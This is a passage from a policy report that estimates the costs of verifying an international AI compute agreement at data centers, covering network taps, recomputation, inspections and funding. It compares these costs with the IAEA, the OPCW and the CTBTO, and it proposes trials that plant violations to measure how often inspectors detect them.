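The most detailed published prices are for network taps. Cankaya priced taps for the outer edge of a site with 200,000 GPUs. If every chip served text, the site would produce about 600 gigabits of traffic a second, and Cankaya allowed for 100 times as much. Tapping that much traffic would take about 150 programmable chips at $5,000 each and 300 optical transceivers at $450 each, or $885,000 of parts. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus 1 data center cost about $9.3 billion. The example site has half as many accelerators as Cankaya's, so its parts would cost about $440,000.

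That price excludes enclosures, installation, spare units and the disks on which the host stores the data behind the hashes. Without the hundredfold allowance, the example site would send out about 300 gigabits a second, or 1.2 million terabytes a year. At an assumed $20 per terabyte, disks to store a year's traffic would cost $24 million, more than 50 times the price of the tap parts. Most of this traffic is repetitive formatting, so compression could reduce the cost considerably.

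Taps inside the site cost more. For the network that connects servers to storage, Cankaya gives 0.3% to 0.5% of the site's cost in the main text and 0.6% to 0.75% in an appendix. The listed parts for a $12 million unit of 256 GPUs total $35,000 to $60,000, which supports the lower range. The higher range makes sense if the operator also has to replace about $37,000 of transceivers.

Capturing all the traffic between accelerators would take far too much storage. Cankaya instead proposes a splitter on every fiber and an optical switch that opens one fiber at a time at random, so that a single programmable chip can hash about 0.01% of the traffic. This costs roughly $25,000 per 256 GPUs, or 0.2%, and reaching deeper into the network could raise it to 1.5%. Transceivers suited to taps add about 0.1% ($5 million at the example site) if the operator orders them with the site, and about 1% ($50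 million) if it has to replace existing ones.

Lost time can cost more than parts. Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life. If the loss is proportional to the delay, holding up the example site for one week to fit taps would cost about $10 million. A faulty tap could also be expensive. Cankaya supposes that 256 GPUs might earn $100,000 a day from serving a model. At that rate, the whole example site would earn $1.6 million an hour. Backup taps would therefore be worth buying even if they doubled the price of the parts.

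In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya expects that a complete retrofit will be politically and commercially acceptable only if it costs less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. These are design targets and don't show that such low costs are achievable.

A secure facility for reruns could cost much more. *Verification for International AI Governance* describes a scheme that combines special hardware in each data center with a shared data center that both sides have checked. Rerunning 1% of the work of 20 million accelerators would take 200,000 trusted accelerators. These would fill two more example sites, which would cost $10 billion at the same building cost. Scher and Thiergart warn that making such a facility trustworthy to both sides might take years of joint work.

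Ansari describes an on-chip metering design that spreads 10,000 small security blocks across a chip and takes up less than 1% of an H100's area. If that raised the price of a $30,000 chip by 1%, the example site would pay $30 million more. Another design routes all of a chip's traffic through a separate guard processor. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip, but each 1% of slowdown would cost the site $22 million a year. Baker and colleagues warn that existing chips may be too insecure to use, in which case replacing 100,000 of them would cost about $3 billion.

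Scher and Thiergart discuss the implementation cost of three methods, but in words instead of dollars:

- Bandwidth limits should need little new technology, but inspectors and physical security could be expensive. One suggested precaution is a metal cage around each group of chips to block radio signals. If the example site's 782 groups each needed a $50,000 cage (an assumed price), the cages would cost $39 million.
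- Sensors that recognize permitted work from a chip's power use and traffic could be "somewhat expensive", and mass production might take months or years. Inspectors would also need temporary access to the host's code, which Scher and Thiergart consider extremely costly in secrecy.
- Training AI models to refuse to help break the agreement would add no computing when the models run, and probably little to the cost of training them. It could still prove very hard to do reliably.

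They estimate that researching a mechanism of "medium" feasibility would take fewer than 200 experts working for a year, or up to $100 million at an assumed $500,000 each. They call their feasibility estimates quick and mostly low-confidence, and they assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks. Installing many of the mechanisms would take thousands of people.

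A measure can also cost an operator far more than the equipment it requires. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes replacing the fast cables between server racks with copper ones that run at ordinary internet speeds. The new cables might cost very little, but losing large-scale training would cost the site $876 million a year in the earlier shutdown example.

The best-known cost estimate for a whole set of rules is openly a guess, and it covers the rules proposed in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. Its rules would require chip factories, chip buyers and data centers to register and accept inspections, and would eventually let either government halt the chips. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the blogger Scott Alexander writes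 that the rules might raise chip prices by "a few percent". He adds that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year. At that rate, a 3% increase would offset about one month of the decline.

That comparison is fair for someone buying chips. But the guess doesn't cover computing lost after the purchase, and cheaper chips would not reduce inspectors' salaries. Alexander also compares the rules with US controls on medicines such as Xanax. The drug costs only $14 a month, but the controls burden doctors and patients with forms, missed prescriptions and shortages. Operators could likewise be much more annoyed than the dollar figures suggest.

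The Institute for Progress (IFP) recommends that the US Congress give the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year. The center has wider duties than verification, so the figure is mainly a guide to what advocates think a public agency in this field might get.

| Estimate | Source and date | Scope | At the example site | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge taps: under 0.01% of site cost | Cankaya, April 2026 | Parts only | $0.4 million | Calculation |
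| Storage network taps: 0.3–0.75% | Cankaya, April 2026 | Parts, with new transceivers at the upper end | $15–38 million | Calculation |
| Taps between accelerators: 0.2–1.5% | Cankaya, April 2026 | Optical links only | $10–75 million | Calculation |
| Complete retrofit: under 10%, ideally under 1% | Cankaya, undated draft | All added hardware | $500 million; $50 million | Target |
| On-chip metering: under 1% of chip area | Ansari, April 2026 | Area, not price | Up to $30 million | Calculation of area; assumed price |
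| Research: under 200 expert-years | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 | One mechanism | Central cost, up to $100 million | Quick judgment; assumed salaries |
| A few percent on chip prices | Astral Codex Ten, 2026 | A full set of chip rules | $90 million at 3% | Guess |
| $84 million a year | IFP, undated | A US agency with wider duties | Central cost | Recommendation |

### Three versions for the example site

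The three versions below assume that a day's work costs $1,000 for the inspectorate's staff and $800 for the operator's, and that equipment lasts five years. A full visit takes 79 days of work, as estimated earlier. With $4,000 in travel for each of six inspectors, the visit costs about $103,000, or $3,000 per inspector-day on site. This seems reasonable, since the OPCW's extra inspections cost about €2,200 per inspector-day.

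| Yearly cost, $ million | Two visits | Taps with 1% recomputation | Resident inspectors with continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 0.1 | 1.6–27 | 1.7–27 |
| Inspectors and analysts | 0.2–0.3 | 0.3–1.0 | 1.0–5.2 |
| Computing | 0.01–4.3 | 22–131 | 0–287 |
| Operator's staff | 0.1 | 0.4–1.8 | 0.7–3.5 |
| Total | 0.4–4.8 | 24–161 | 3.4–323 |

For occasional visits, almost all of the variation in cost depends on whether spare servers take over while inspectors open the others or a training run has to pause. The cameras and seals cost $500,000.

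The cheapest version with taps has them only at the edge of the site, priced at five times the cost of their parts, and stores 90 days of traffic. The most expensive has taps at every level, for $113 million, and stores a full year of traffic. Both include one visit a year, one to four analysts to judge mismatches, and $22 million of recomputation. The largest uncertainty is the slowdown from making the operator's software repeatable. The table includes a slowdown of up to 5%, or $110 million, but the actual slowdown could be much higher.

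Resident inspectors would work alongside permanent equipment. The lower figure assumes two residents, two analysts, edge taps and no lost computing. The upper figure assumes ten residents, ten analysts, taps at every level, and an operator that loses 13% of its computing by saving intermediate results for inspectors. Each resident costs $300,000 a year, including housing and travel.

The lower figure for resident inspectors is well below the lower figure for recomputation because it includes no reruns, so the inspectors would have weaker evidence of what the chips computed. Adding 1% recomputation would raise the lower figure for resident inspectors to about $25 million.

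Computing is the largest cost at the upper end of all three ranges, and also at the lower end for recomputation. One percent of the site's computing is worth as much as 42 resident inspectors with an analyst each. Adding inspectors would therefore be cheaper than using a device that slows the site wherever people can do the same job, though they cannot rerun a training step by hand.

The result also depends on the price of an accelerator-hour. Cankaya's example of $100,000 a day for 256 GPUs works out at about $16 per accelerator-hour, more than six times the $2.50 assumed here. An operator earning that much would lose $28 million from the two training pauses in the first version, not $4.3 million, while one with idle chips might lose almost nothing.

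### From one site to two hundred

The next table adds central costs, assumed to be $40 million a year for visits (slightly more than the OPCW's whole verification budget) and $150 million for the other two versions. About $118 million of the $150 million matches the IAEA's verification spending outside its three inspection divisions, and the rest is for research and securing the shared facility.

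| Example sites | Two visits | Taps with 1% recomputation | Resident inspectors with continuous monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $44–88 million | $0.4–1.8 billion | $0.2–3.4 billion |
| 50 | $60–280 million | $1.4–8.2 billion | $0.3–16 billion |
| 200 | $120 million–1.0 billion | $5.0–32 billion | $0.8–65 billion |

Central costs make up 90% of the total cost of the cheapest visits regime with ten sites, but only 3% of the total for the cheapest recomputation regime with 200 sites. A government that wants to spend less on visits should look for savings at headquarters, while one that uses recomputation should start by reducing the amount of work that inspectors rerun.

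Spreading the same chips over smaller sites raises the total cost of visits. A visit to a site with 10,000 accelerators would take about 24 days of work and four trips, and cost $40,000. Visiting 2,000 such sites twice a year would cost $160 million, compared with $41 million for the 200 large ones. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters. Scher and Thiergart say that watching the 50 largest data centers might be enough if technology develops favorably, but they think a regime will probably have to cover much more computing, especially over time.

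### Next to New START, the OPCW and the IAEA

The comparison uses 2026 prices and an assumed rate of $1.15 per euro. The OPCW and IAEA figures come from their 2026 budgets, so they need only a currency conversion. New START has no comparable public figure. Its row multiplies this section's rate of $3,000 per inspector-day by the 280 inspector-days that one side might have used in a full year, and it excludes the costs of satellites and headquarters.

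| Regime | Inspectorate's yearly cost | Average | Host costs that this leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START, one side | $0.8 million (calculation) | $47,000 per inspection | Escorts, lodging, transport, delayed work at bases |
| OPCW | $38 million | $182,000 per industry inspection | Plant staff, declarations, national escorts |
| IAEA | $197 million | $152,000 per location | Plant staff, record-keeping, national offices |
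| AI, two visits at 200 sites | $100–120 million | $0.5–0.6 million per site | $22–880 million |
| AI, taps with 1% recomputation at 200 sites | $4.7–9.3 billion | $23–46 million per site | $0.3–23 billion |
| AI, resident inspectors at 200 sites | $0.5–5.7 billion | $2–29 million per site | $0.4–59 billion |

The AI rows assume that the inspectorate pays for cameras, taps and recomputation, while the host pays for storage, its own staff and any slowdown. The OPCW and IAEA averages are not quite comparable because they include work at chemical weapons sites and at very small nuclear locations.

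The estimate for AI visits may be too low. The OPCW's 2024 spending per inspector-day, raised by 3% a year for inflation, is about $12,100, and the IAEA spends about $14,000 per calendar day in the field. At those rates, the roughly 13,400 inspector-days for two visits to 200 sites would cost $160 million to $190 million.

A regime based on site visits would cost its inspectorate about as much as existing inspection regimes. Recomputation would cost 24 to 47 times as much as IAEA verification. Most of the difference comes from the price of the AI computing needed to repeat computations, whereas inspectors at a chemical plant don't have to repeat its production.

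Those sums are much smaller than what companies spend on data centers. Two hundred example sites would cost $1 trillion to build, or $200 billion a year if their owners replaced them every five years. The visits regime, including host costs, would add between 0.06% and 0.5% to that annual cost, and taps with recomputation between 2.5% and 16%.

One percent of $200 billion is still $2 billion, ten times what the IAEA spends on verification. The parts for edge taps would cost less than 0.01% of construction, but for 200 sites they would come to $88 million, more than twice the OPCW's yearly verification budget. The $84 million that IFP recommends would pay for 1% recomputation at fewer than four example sites. A company could add these sums to a construction loan, but a public agency would have to ask for the money from governments that have held the IAEA's budget flat.

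### Who should pay?

If the inspecting party pays only for its own inspectors, a visit costs it about $100,000 but can cost the operator $2.1 million. The inspecting party then has little reason to choose the less disruptive method, and a rival might welcome the operator's loss. A poor member might be unable to afford any inspections.

Charging the inspecting party for lost computing would discourage needless pauses. But an operator paid in full would have no reason to keep a pause short and might exaggerate its losses. A fixed rate slightly below the usual loss would give both sides a reason to finish quickly. The agreement could refund the inspecting party if it found a violation, so that the charge did not discourage it from acting on well-founded suspicions.

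If the host state pays, inspectors can demand more without spending more. The host saves money on every visit it blocks or shortens, and might justify this as careful use of public funds. A firm quota would matter most under this arrangement. The state could recover some of the money through its tax policy. Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown* assumes no sales tax on data center equipment, because most US states exempt it. At a 6% tax rate, the exemption on $3 billion of chips would be worth $180 million, more than the $113 million for taps at every level. A state could make monitoring equipment a condition of the exemption.

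Charging the operator for inspections gives it a reason to keep accurate records, hold spare servers and order suitable transceivers from the start. It also gives it reasons to lobby against inspections or move its chips elsewhere. A fee for each inspector-day would reward the inspectorate for staying longer and the operator for rushing the visit. A flat yearly fee avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the length of a visit.

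Paying for inspections would not remove every reason companies have to obstruct them. Belfield recounts that US pharmaceutical companies lobbied in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets, and free inspections would hardly have changed their minds. AI companies may have the same fear about their models, so the agreement would need managed access no matter who paid for inspections.

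Under assessed contributions, all members split the bill by a formula, as they do at the IAEA. No single rival controls the money for an inspection, which makes it harder to use inspections to harass a particular member. But a member that hosts no AI data centers pays only a small part of the budget and loses no computing, so it gives up little by voting for intrusive inspections. A member that hosts half the world's chips bears half the losses, so it may vote for too few inspections, and it can also delay its contribution when inspections become inconvenient.

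The formula would be hard to defend for the expensive methods. A member assessed at 1% would pay about $2 million a year for verification on the scale of the IAEA's, but $47 million to $93 million for taps with recomputation at 200 sites, and it might have no large clusters of its own.

A levy on computing power, the alternative suggested earlier, would need to raise $5 or $6 per accelerator each year to cover the inspectorate's costs for two annual visits, or $235 to $465 for taps with recomputation. At the assumed price, an accelerator's yearly computing is worth $21,900, so even a $465 levy would be about 2% of that. Members could pay central costs through assessed contributions, so that the inspectorate could still fund its headquarters if operators moved their chips. To keep large hosts from withholding the levy, the agreement could require payment in advance into a reserve that the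 inspectorate controls.

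## How could a trial measure these burdens reliably?

Most of the AI figures so far are based on assumptions, such as ten seconds to read a server's label or 15 minutes to service a camera. A trial could replace many of these assumptions with measurements. Governments have held practice inspections for several arms control agreements, mainly to find out whether inspectors could do the job. The best-documented ones produced much less evidence on how much the inspections burdened the people being inspected.

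### What earlier trials recorded

While governments were negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention at the Conference on Disarmament, several of them practiced inspecting chemical sites. New Zealand reported to the conference on a national trial inspection in February 1991. A year later, Australia reported on a trial at a plant in one of the lower-risk classes. Those classes made up 140 of the 200 inspections the OPCW planned for 2024. Another report from the early 1990s covered two joint practice challenge inspections.

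A government that runs a trial inspection of its own industry can expect the host to cooperate. Each delegation also wrote its own report, so hours and disruption would be hard to compare between countries unless the delegations all happened to record them the same way.

Britain and Norway practiced checking that a country had taken apart a nuclear warhead. *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2010) describes a visit in June 2009 in which Norwegians played the nuclear-armed host and Britons the inspectors. Over several days, the inspectors tracked a mock bomb containing radioactive cobalt through a dismantling process they mostly could not watch. They swept rooms for hidden radioactive material, sealed doors and containers, and compared photographs of the seals.

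The paper calls the sweeps very time-consuming and the seals slow to apply and check, but it doesn't report how many hours either took. The host had too few escorts, so inspectors sometimes outnumbered them and could take measurements unsupervised. Both teams ended with high confidence in the result, although they had no metric for it. The building was a mock-up with no production to interrupt, and nobody on the host's side tried to cheat.

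In December 2010 the UK and Norway swapped roles for a three-day exercise in Britain. The planners told the host team to put security first and to react to requests instead of offering help. According to the UK-Norway Initiative's follow-up paper, also titled *The United Kingdom – Norway Initiative* (2012), the host allowed two visits to the storage building, each with at most four inspectors for 75 minutes. The inspectors therefore had at most ten inspector-hours in the building, and changing into protective clothing took up part of that time.

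This inspection was very light if measured only by inspector time, but the inspectors had little confidence in what they learned and could not identify possible routes for secretly removing material.

The two governments later made confidence in verification one of their three research areas, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). Confidence is hard to measure reliably, though. FAS's *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* reports that a similar US–British exercise in 2010 and 2011 showed how easily participants could lose confidence.

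The nuclear test ban organization (CTBTO) held a much larger trial in Jordan in late 2014. It spent four years preparing and brought 150 tonnes of equipment and more than 200 experts, according to CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014). *Did Maridia Conduct a Nuclear Test Explosion?* (Mackby, 2015) describes how 40 inspectors searched 1,000 square kilometers for signs of a secret underground test by a fictional state. The organizers had set off three chemical explosions to create seismic signals and added radioactive gases to some of the samples. Only the team controlling the exercise knew the scenario in advance.

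During the first phase, the inspectors made 137 field missions and marked 29 areas of interest. They later found strong evidence of a test at one of these areas. Experts at the exercise noted that some inspectors had missed obvious clues, underestimated travel times and taken too few samples.

The teams worked 12 to 14 hours a day. If all 40 inspectors did so throughout the 30-day inspection, they used 1,800 to 2,100 inspector-days of eight hours. This is an upper limit, because Mackby gives no log of hours by task. The exercise is also weak evidence of how long an inspection takes, because the treaty allows up to 130 days and the organizers compressed a 25-day first phase into ten. The host team had about 25 people, fewer than a real host would use, so its hours would also be a poor guide to a real host's.

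Even the cost of the CTBTO's field exercise is unclear. Kimball's *CTBTO Conducts Major Field Exercise* gave an estimate of $10.3 million at the launch, including in-kind contributions. Mackby later reported $10 million from the CTBTO and another $10 million in money and in-kind help from the EU and ten countries. The exercise may have gone over budget, or the first figure may have left out some contributions. Neither figure separates the host's costs from the inspectorate's.

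The CTBTO scheduled its next such exercise in Namibia from October 10 to November 20, 2026, with about 250 experts and a group of external evaluators, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo* (Hartman, 2026) gives a cost of N$150 million, or about $9 million at an assumed 17 Namibian dollars to the US dollar. The Namibian exercise would be a better precedent than Jordan for estimating burdens if the evaluators published hours by task and a separate account for the host.

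### Measuring an AI inspection

Belfield puts trial audits and inspections of data centers in the last of five phases for building an International AI Agency. A small trial could come much earlier, and governments could use its results to decide what the rules should require. The trial would need a willing operator, a team of inspectors and a confidentiality agreement.

The operator would first give the inspectors a list of its hardware. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers compulsory lists of this kind hardly feasible for now, because no international body has the authority to demand them. An operator that volunteered for the trial could provide one privately.

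Before any inspectors arrive, the organizers should record how the cluster normally performs. A month of records may not be enough. If the site's daily output normally varies by about 3% (one standard deviation), comparing 28 days with a monitoring device to 28 days without it would give an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of about 2.2%. To have the same chance of detecting a 1% slowdown, the organizers would need about 141 days with the device and 141 without it.

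Testers could measure the slowdown much faster by repeating one test job on the same servers, with the device switched on and off in random order. If identical runs varied by only 0.5%, six runs with the device on and six with it off would be enough. The test job would have to resemble the operator's real work, because in earlier measurements the same method slowed one workload by 1% and another by 13%.

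During a visit, all inspectors and host staff would log their time by task, including preparation, escorting and waiting. Waiting is easy to overlook, but if six inspectors each waited an hour a day for an escort during a five-and-a-half-day visit, they would lose about four inspector-days, or 12% of the estimated total. An observer should keep the log, or at least check it, because people who fill in time sheets at the end of the day tend to guess.

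The organizers should measure lost accelerator-hours from machine records, since neither side can estimate them fairly from memory. For each minute, they would classify each accelerator as doing the host's work, idle, broken, or unavailable because of verification. They would also count the time a job takes to return to normal speed. If the example site needed 40 minutes to recover after a four-hour pause, the loss would rise by about 67,000 accelerator-hours, worth $167,000.

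Deciding what caused an interruption will be harder. At the breakdown rate estimated earlier, a training run across the whole example site would stop about 260 times in five and a half days even with no inspectors there. That number would normally vary by about 16 in either direction, so ten extra stops caused by inspectors would not show up in the total. The organizers would have to trace each stop to a particular server and agree beforehand on which stops count as caused by the inspection.

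Both sides should timestamp each stage from the decision to inspect until the finding, and record who was holding up the next stage. In Jordan, the host claimed that permission for large drilling machines usually took three weeks, and delayed them for a few days. An AI trial should let such disputes continue until the two sides resolve them. If the organizers set a date by which the inspectors must finish, they will learn very little about how long it takes to reach a finding.

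The inspectorate and the host should each keep a cost account, and a third account should cover the costs of running the trial itself. In Jordan, each field team included people who controlled the scenario, evaluated the work or managed the exercise. A real inspection would not need them, so their wages should not count toward the burden.

### Planting violations

The trial should also test whether inspectors can find cheating. A small control team would draw lots to choose some of the visits, then plant violations there, such as an unregistered server, a swapped serial number or a harmless training job labeled as inference. Neither the inspectors nor their escorts would know which visits had been chosen.

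A few successful trials are weak evidence that an inspection method is reliable. A method that finds a violation only half the time would still pass half of its trials. The CTBTO's exercise in Jordan tested its inspectors on only one scenario. Afterwards, the organization's head said it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us", though the CTBTO also has a worldwide network of sensors.

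If inspectors find every planted violation, the organizers need to plant 14 to show with 95% confidence that the true detection rate is at least 80%, and 29 to show that it is at least 90%. False alarms are just as hard to measure. If inspectors made 30 visits to sites with no planted violation and raised no false alarms, that would show only that the false alarm rate is below about 10%.

Few operators would put up with dozens of full visits, so the organizers should test the separate tasks many times instead. For example, the control team could alter 30 servers and mix them with unaltered ones for inspectors to open. If the inspectors recognized 15 of the altered servers, their recognition rate would be 50%, give or take about 18 percentage points. At a site where 1% of servers are altered, inspectors opening the earlier sample of 298 would then have between a 62% and 87% chance of finding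 at least one altered server.

Testing tasks separately would not show whether inspectors can put the clues together. The trial would still need some full visits to test that, and the organizers should report those results as individual cases rather than as a percentage.

### When the cheaper procedure costs more

All the figures in the following comparison are invented. A quick check costs the two sides $50,000 in total, and a full check costs $200,000. Each false alarm costs another $1 million, about as much as pausing the example site for four hours.

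| | Quick check | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one visit | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of finding a violation | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of a false alarm at a clean site | 5% | 2.5% |
| Violations missed in 100 visits, if 20 sites are cheating | 14 | 2 |
| Visits needed for at least a 90% chance of finding a violation | 7 | 1 |
| Cost of those visits | $350,000 | $200,000 |
| Average cost at a clean site, with false alarms | $700,000 | $225,000 |

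A trial that recorded only burden would make the quick check look better, because it costs a quarter as much as the full check. But inspectors would need seven quick checks to find violations as reliably as they would with one full check, and this would cost an honest operator and the inspectorate about three times as much. The figure of seven also assumes that each quick check has an independent chance of finding the violation. If a server is hidden behind a false wall, inspectors who never measure the room may miss it all seven times.

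The quick check could still be the better choice for another task, such as confirming that a site has not doubled in size. The organizers should therefore report burden, detection rate and false alarms together for each kind of violation. If they reported burden alone, an inspectorate could lower its figure by looking less carefully, and a host could lower it by showing inspectors less, as in the 2010 exercise.

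### Three sources of bias

An operator that volunteers for a trial is probably well organized and on good terms with the inspectors, and it may have less to hide than most. In the British and Norwegian exercises, the inspectors' confidence fell when the host became less helpful, which suggests that the host's attitude matters a good deal. But the countries had also swapped roles and moved to a site with stricter security, and those changes may have contributed to the fall.

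An AI trial could test the effect of deliberate obstruction by telling some randomly chosen host teams to use every right the agreement gives them to delay or restrict inspectors. Independent observers could then judge whether each delay came from a real safety rule or from the host's tactics. But no one in a trial faces sanctions or stands to gain a secret AI model. A government with those motives might obstruct inspectors far more than any volunteer would, or refuse to admit them at all.

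The second bias comes from inexperience. On a first visit, inspectors get lost and escorts look up the rules. Suppose each doubling of the number of visits cuts the time per visit by 20%, which is common in manufacturing but only an assumption here. If the first visit took 33 inspector-days, the second would take 26, the fourth 21 and the eighth 17. A trial that stopped after one visit would make the long-run burden look about twice as high as it is.

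Repeat visits would reveal this trend, but they would also give the host practice in hiding things. The UK-Norway Initiative also found that hosts and inspectors grew friendlier as the 2009 visit went on. This can build trust and save time, but it may also make inspectors less suspicious. The organizers could send some experienced inspectors to a new site and some new inspectors to one that has been inspected before, to separate knowledge of the building from skill at the job.

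Improvement between trials is harder to interpret. IPS's *Searching for Evidence of a Nuclear Test* (2014) quotes a description of the CTBTO's 2008 exercise in Kazakhstan as "only a test drive around the block". Inspectors used ten techniques there and 15 in the later exercise in Jordan. The country, the scenario and many of the participants also changed, so comparing the hours spent on each exercise would not show how much time experience had saved.

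Testing on a small cluster can cause the largest of the three errors. Suppose inspectors pull a server out of a training run on 64 accelerators, and the run takes three minutes to recover. The operator loses 3.2 accelerator-hours. Multiplying this by 298 servers to estimate the burden at the example site gives about 950 accelerator-hours, worth $2,400. But removing each server there would interrupt all 100,000 accelerators, so removing the 298 one at a time would cost $3.7 million, almost 1,600 times the estimate.

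A trial on a partly idle cluster would be misleading for a similar reason. If a fifth of the accelerators are idle, the operator can move work off the servers that inspectors want to open and lose almost nothing. The organizers should therefore publish how busy the cluster was and schedule at least one visit during a large training run that the operator needs. They may have to pay for the interruption, but pausing the whole example site for four hours would cost a twentieth as much as the Jordan exercise.

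A trial would learn more from visiting varied sites than from visiting one site many times. Four sites with three visits each could cover training, inference and rented computers, at two or three sizes. At the earlier price of $103,000 for a full visit, the 12 visits would cost the inspectorate about $1.2 million, before paying for observers, planted violations and lost computing. Four sites would still be too few to represent the world's data centers, especially if no military or secret ones take part.

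### How much burden is acceptable?

Before the trial, the organizers could agree on limits that a method has to meet, including a minimum detection rate and a maximum false-alarm rate. They might limit downtime to 0.1% of the year, or 8.76 hours for the whole site. That would allow the example site at most two four-hour pauses a year.

A cost limit set as a percentage must state what it is a percentage of. If the site's $5 billion construction cost is spread over five years, 1% of yearly spending is $10 million, while 1% of the value of its computing is $22 million. Under either limit, the earlier estimates would be enough to judge two of the three regimes before the trial began. Two visits a year would pass, at $0.4 million to $4.8 million, and taps with 1% recomputation would fail, at $24 million to $161 million. Resident inspectors with continuous monitoring, at $3.4 million to $323 million,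 could pass or fail, so a trial would be needed to find out. With a limit of $50 million, taps could also pass or fail.

The parties should agree on limits before the trial. Otherwise, if monitoring slowed the computers by 1.4%, the operator could claim that anything above 1% was intolerable, while the inspectorate could argue that 2% was reasonable. The parties should also agree on how to treat uncertainty. If the measured slowdown is 0.8%, give or take 0.5 percentage points, the true figure could be above or below a limit of 1%. If the method passes unless it clearly exceeds the limit, the operator may have to accept too large a slowdown. If it must be clearly below the limit to pass, the governments that want verification may lose a method that was acceptable.

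The *Report of On-Site Inspection Workshop-16* similarly proposes weighing how effective each part of a test-ban inspection is against how mature it is, and using measurable criteria to set priorities. The test-ban organization's policymaking bodies would then choose the milestones. This division of labor seems sensible because engineers can measure a slowdown but have no special authority to decide how much of it a country should accept.

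The main objection to fixed limits is that an acceptable burden depends on what the agreement is for. A government that believes a ban on large training runs will prevent a catastrophe might accept losing 10% of its computing, but find 0.1% too much for a rule that only requires companies to report their chips. In the comparison above, 100 full checks cost $13 million more than 100 quick ones, including the cost of false alarms, and find 12 more violations, at about $1.1 million each. That would be well worth the money if each additional violation were a secret attempt to build a dangerous model, but not if most were clerical errors.

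The objection is right about a single universal limit, but governments usually know what kind of agreement they are discussing. Before the trial starts, they could set one limit for a reporting rule and a higher one for a training ban. They may still disagree about how dangerous AI is, and new models could change their minds before the results come in. If they then want to change a limit, they should have to publish the old limit beside the new one and explain what has changed.
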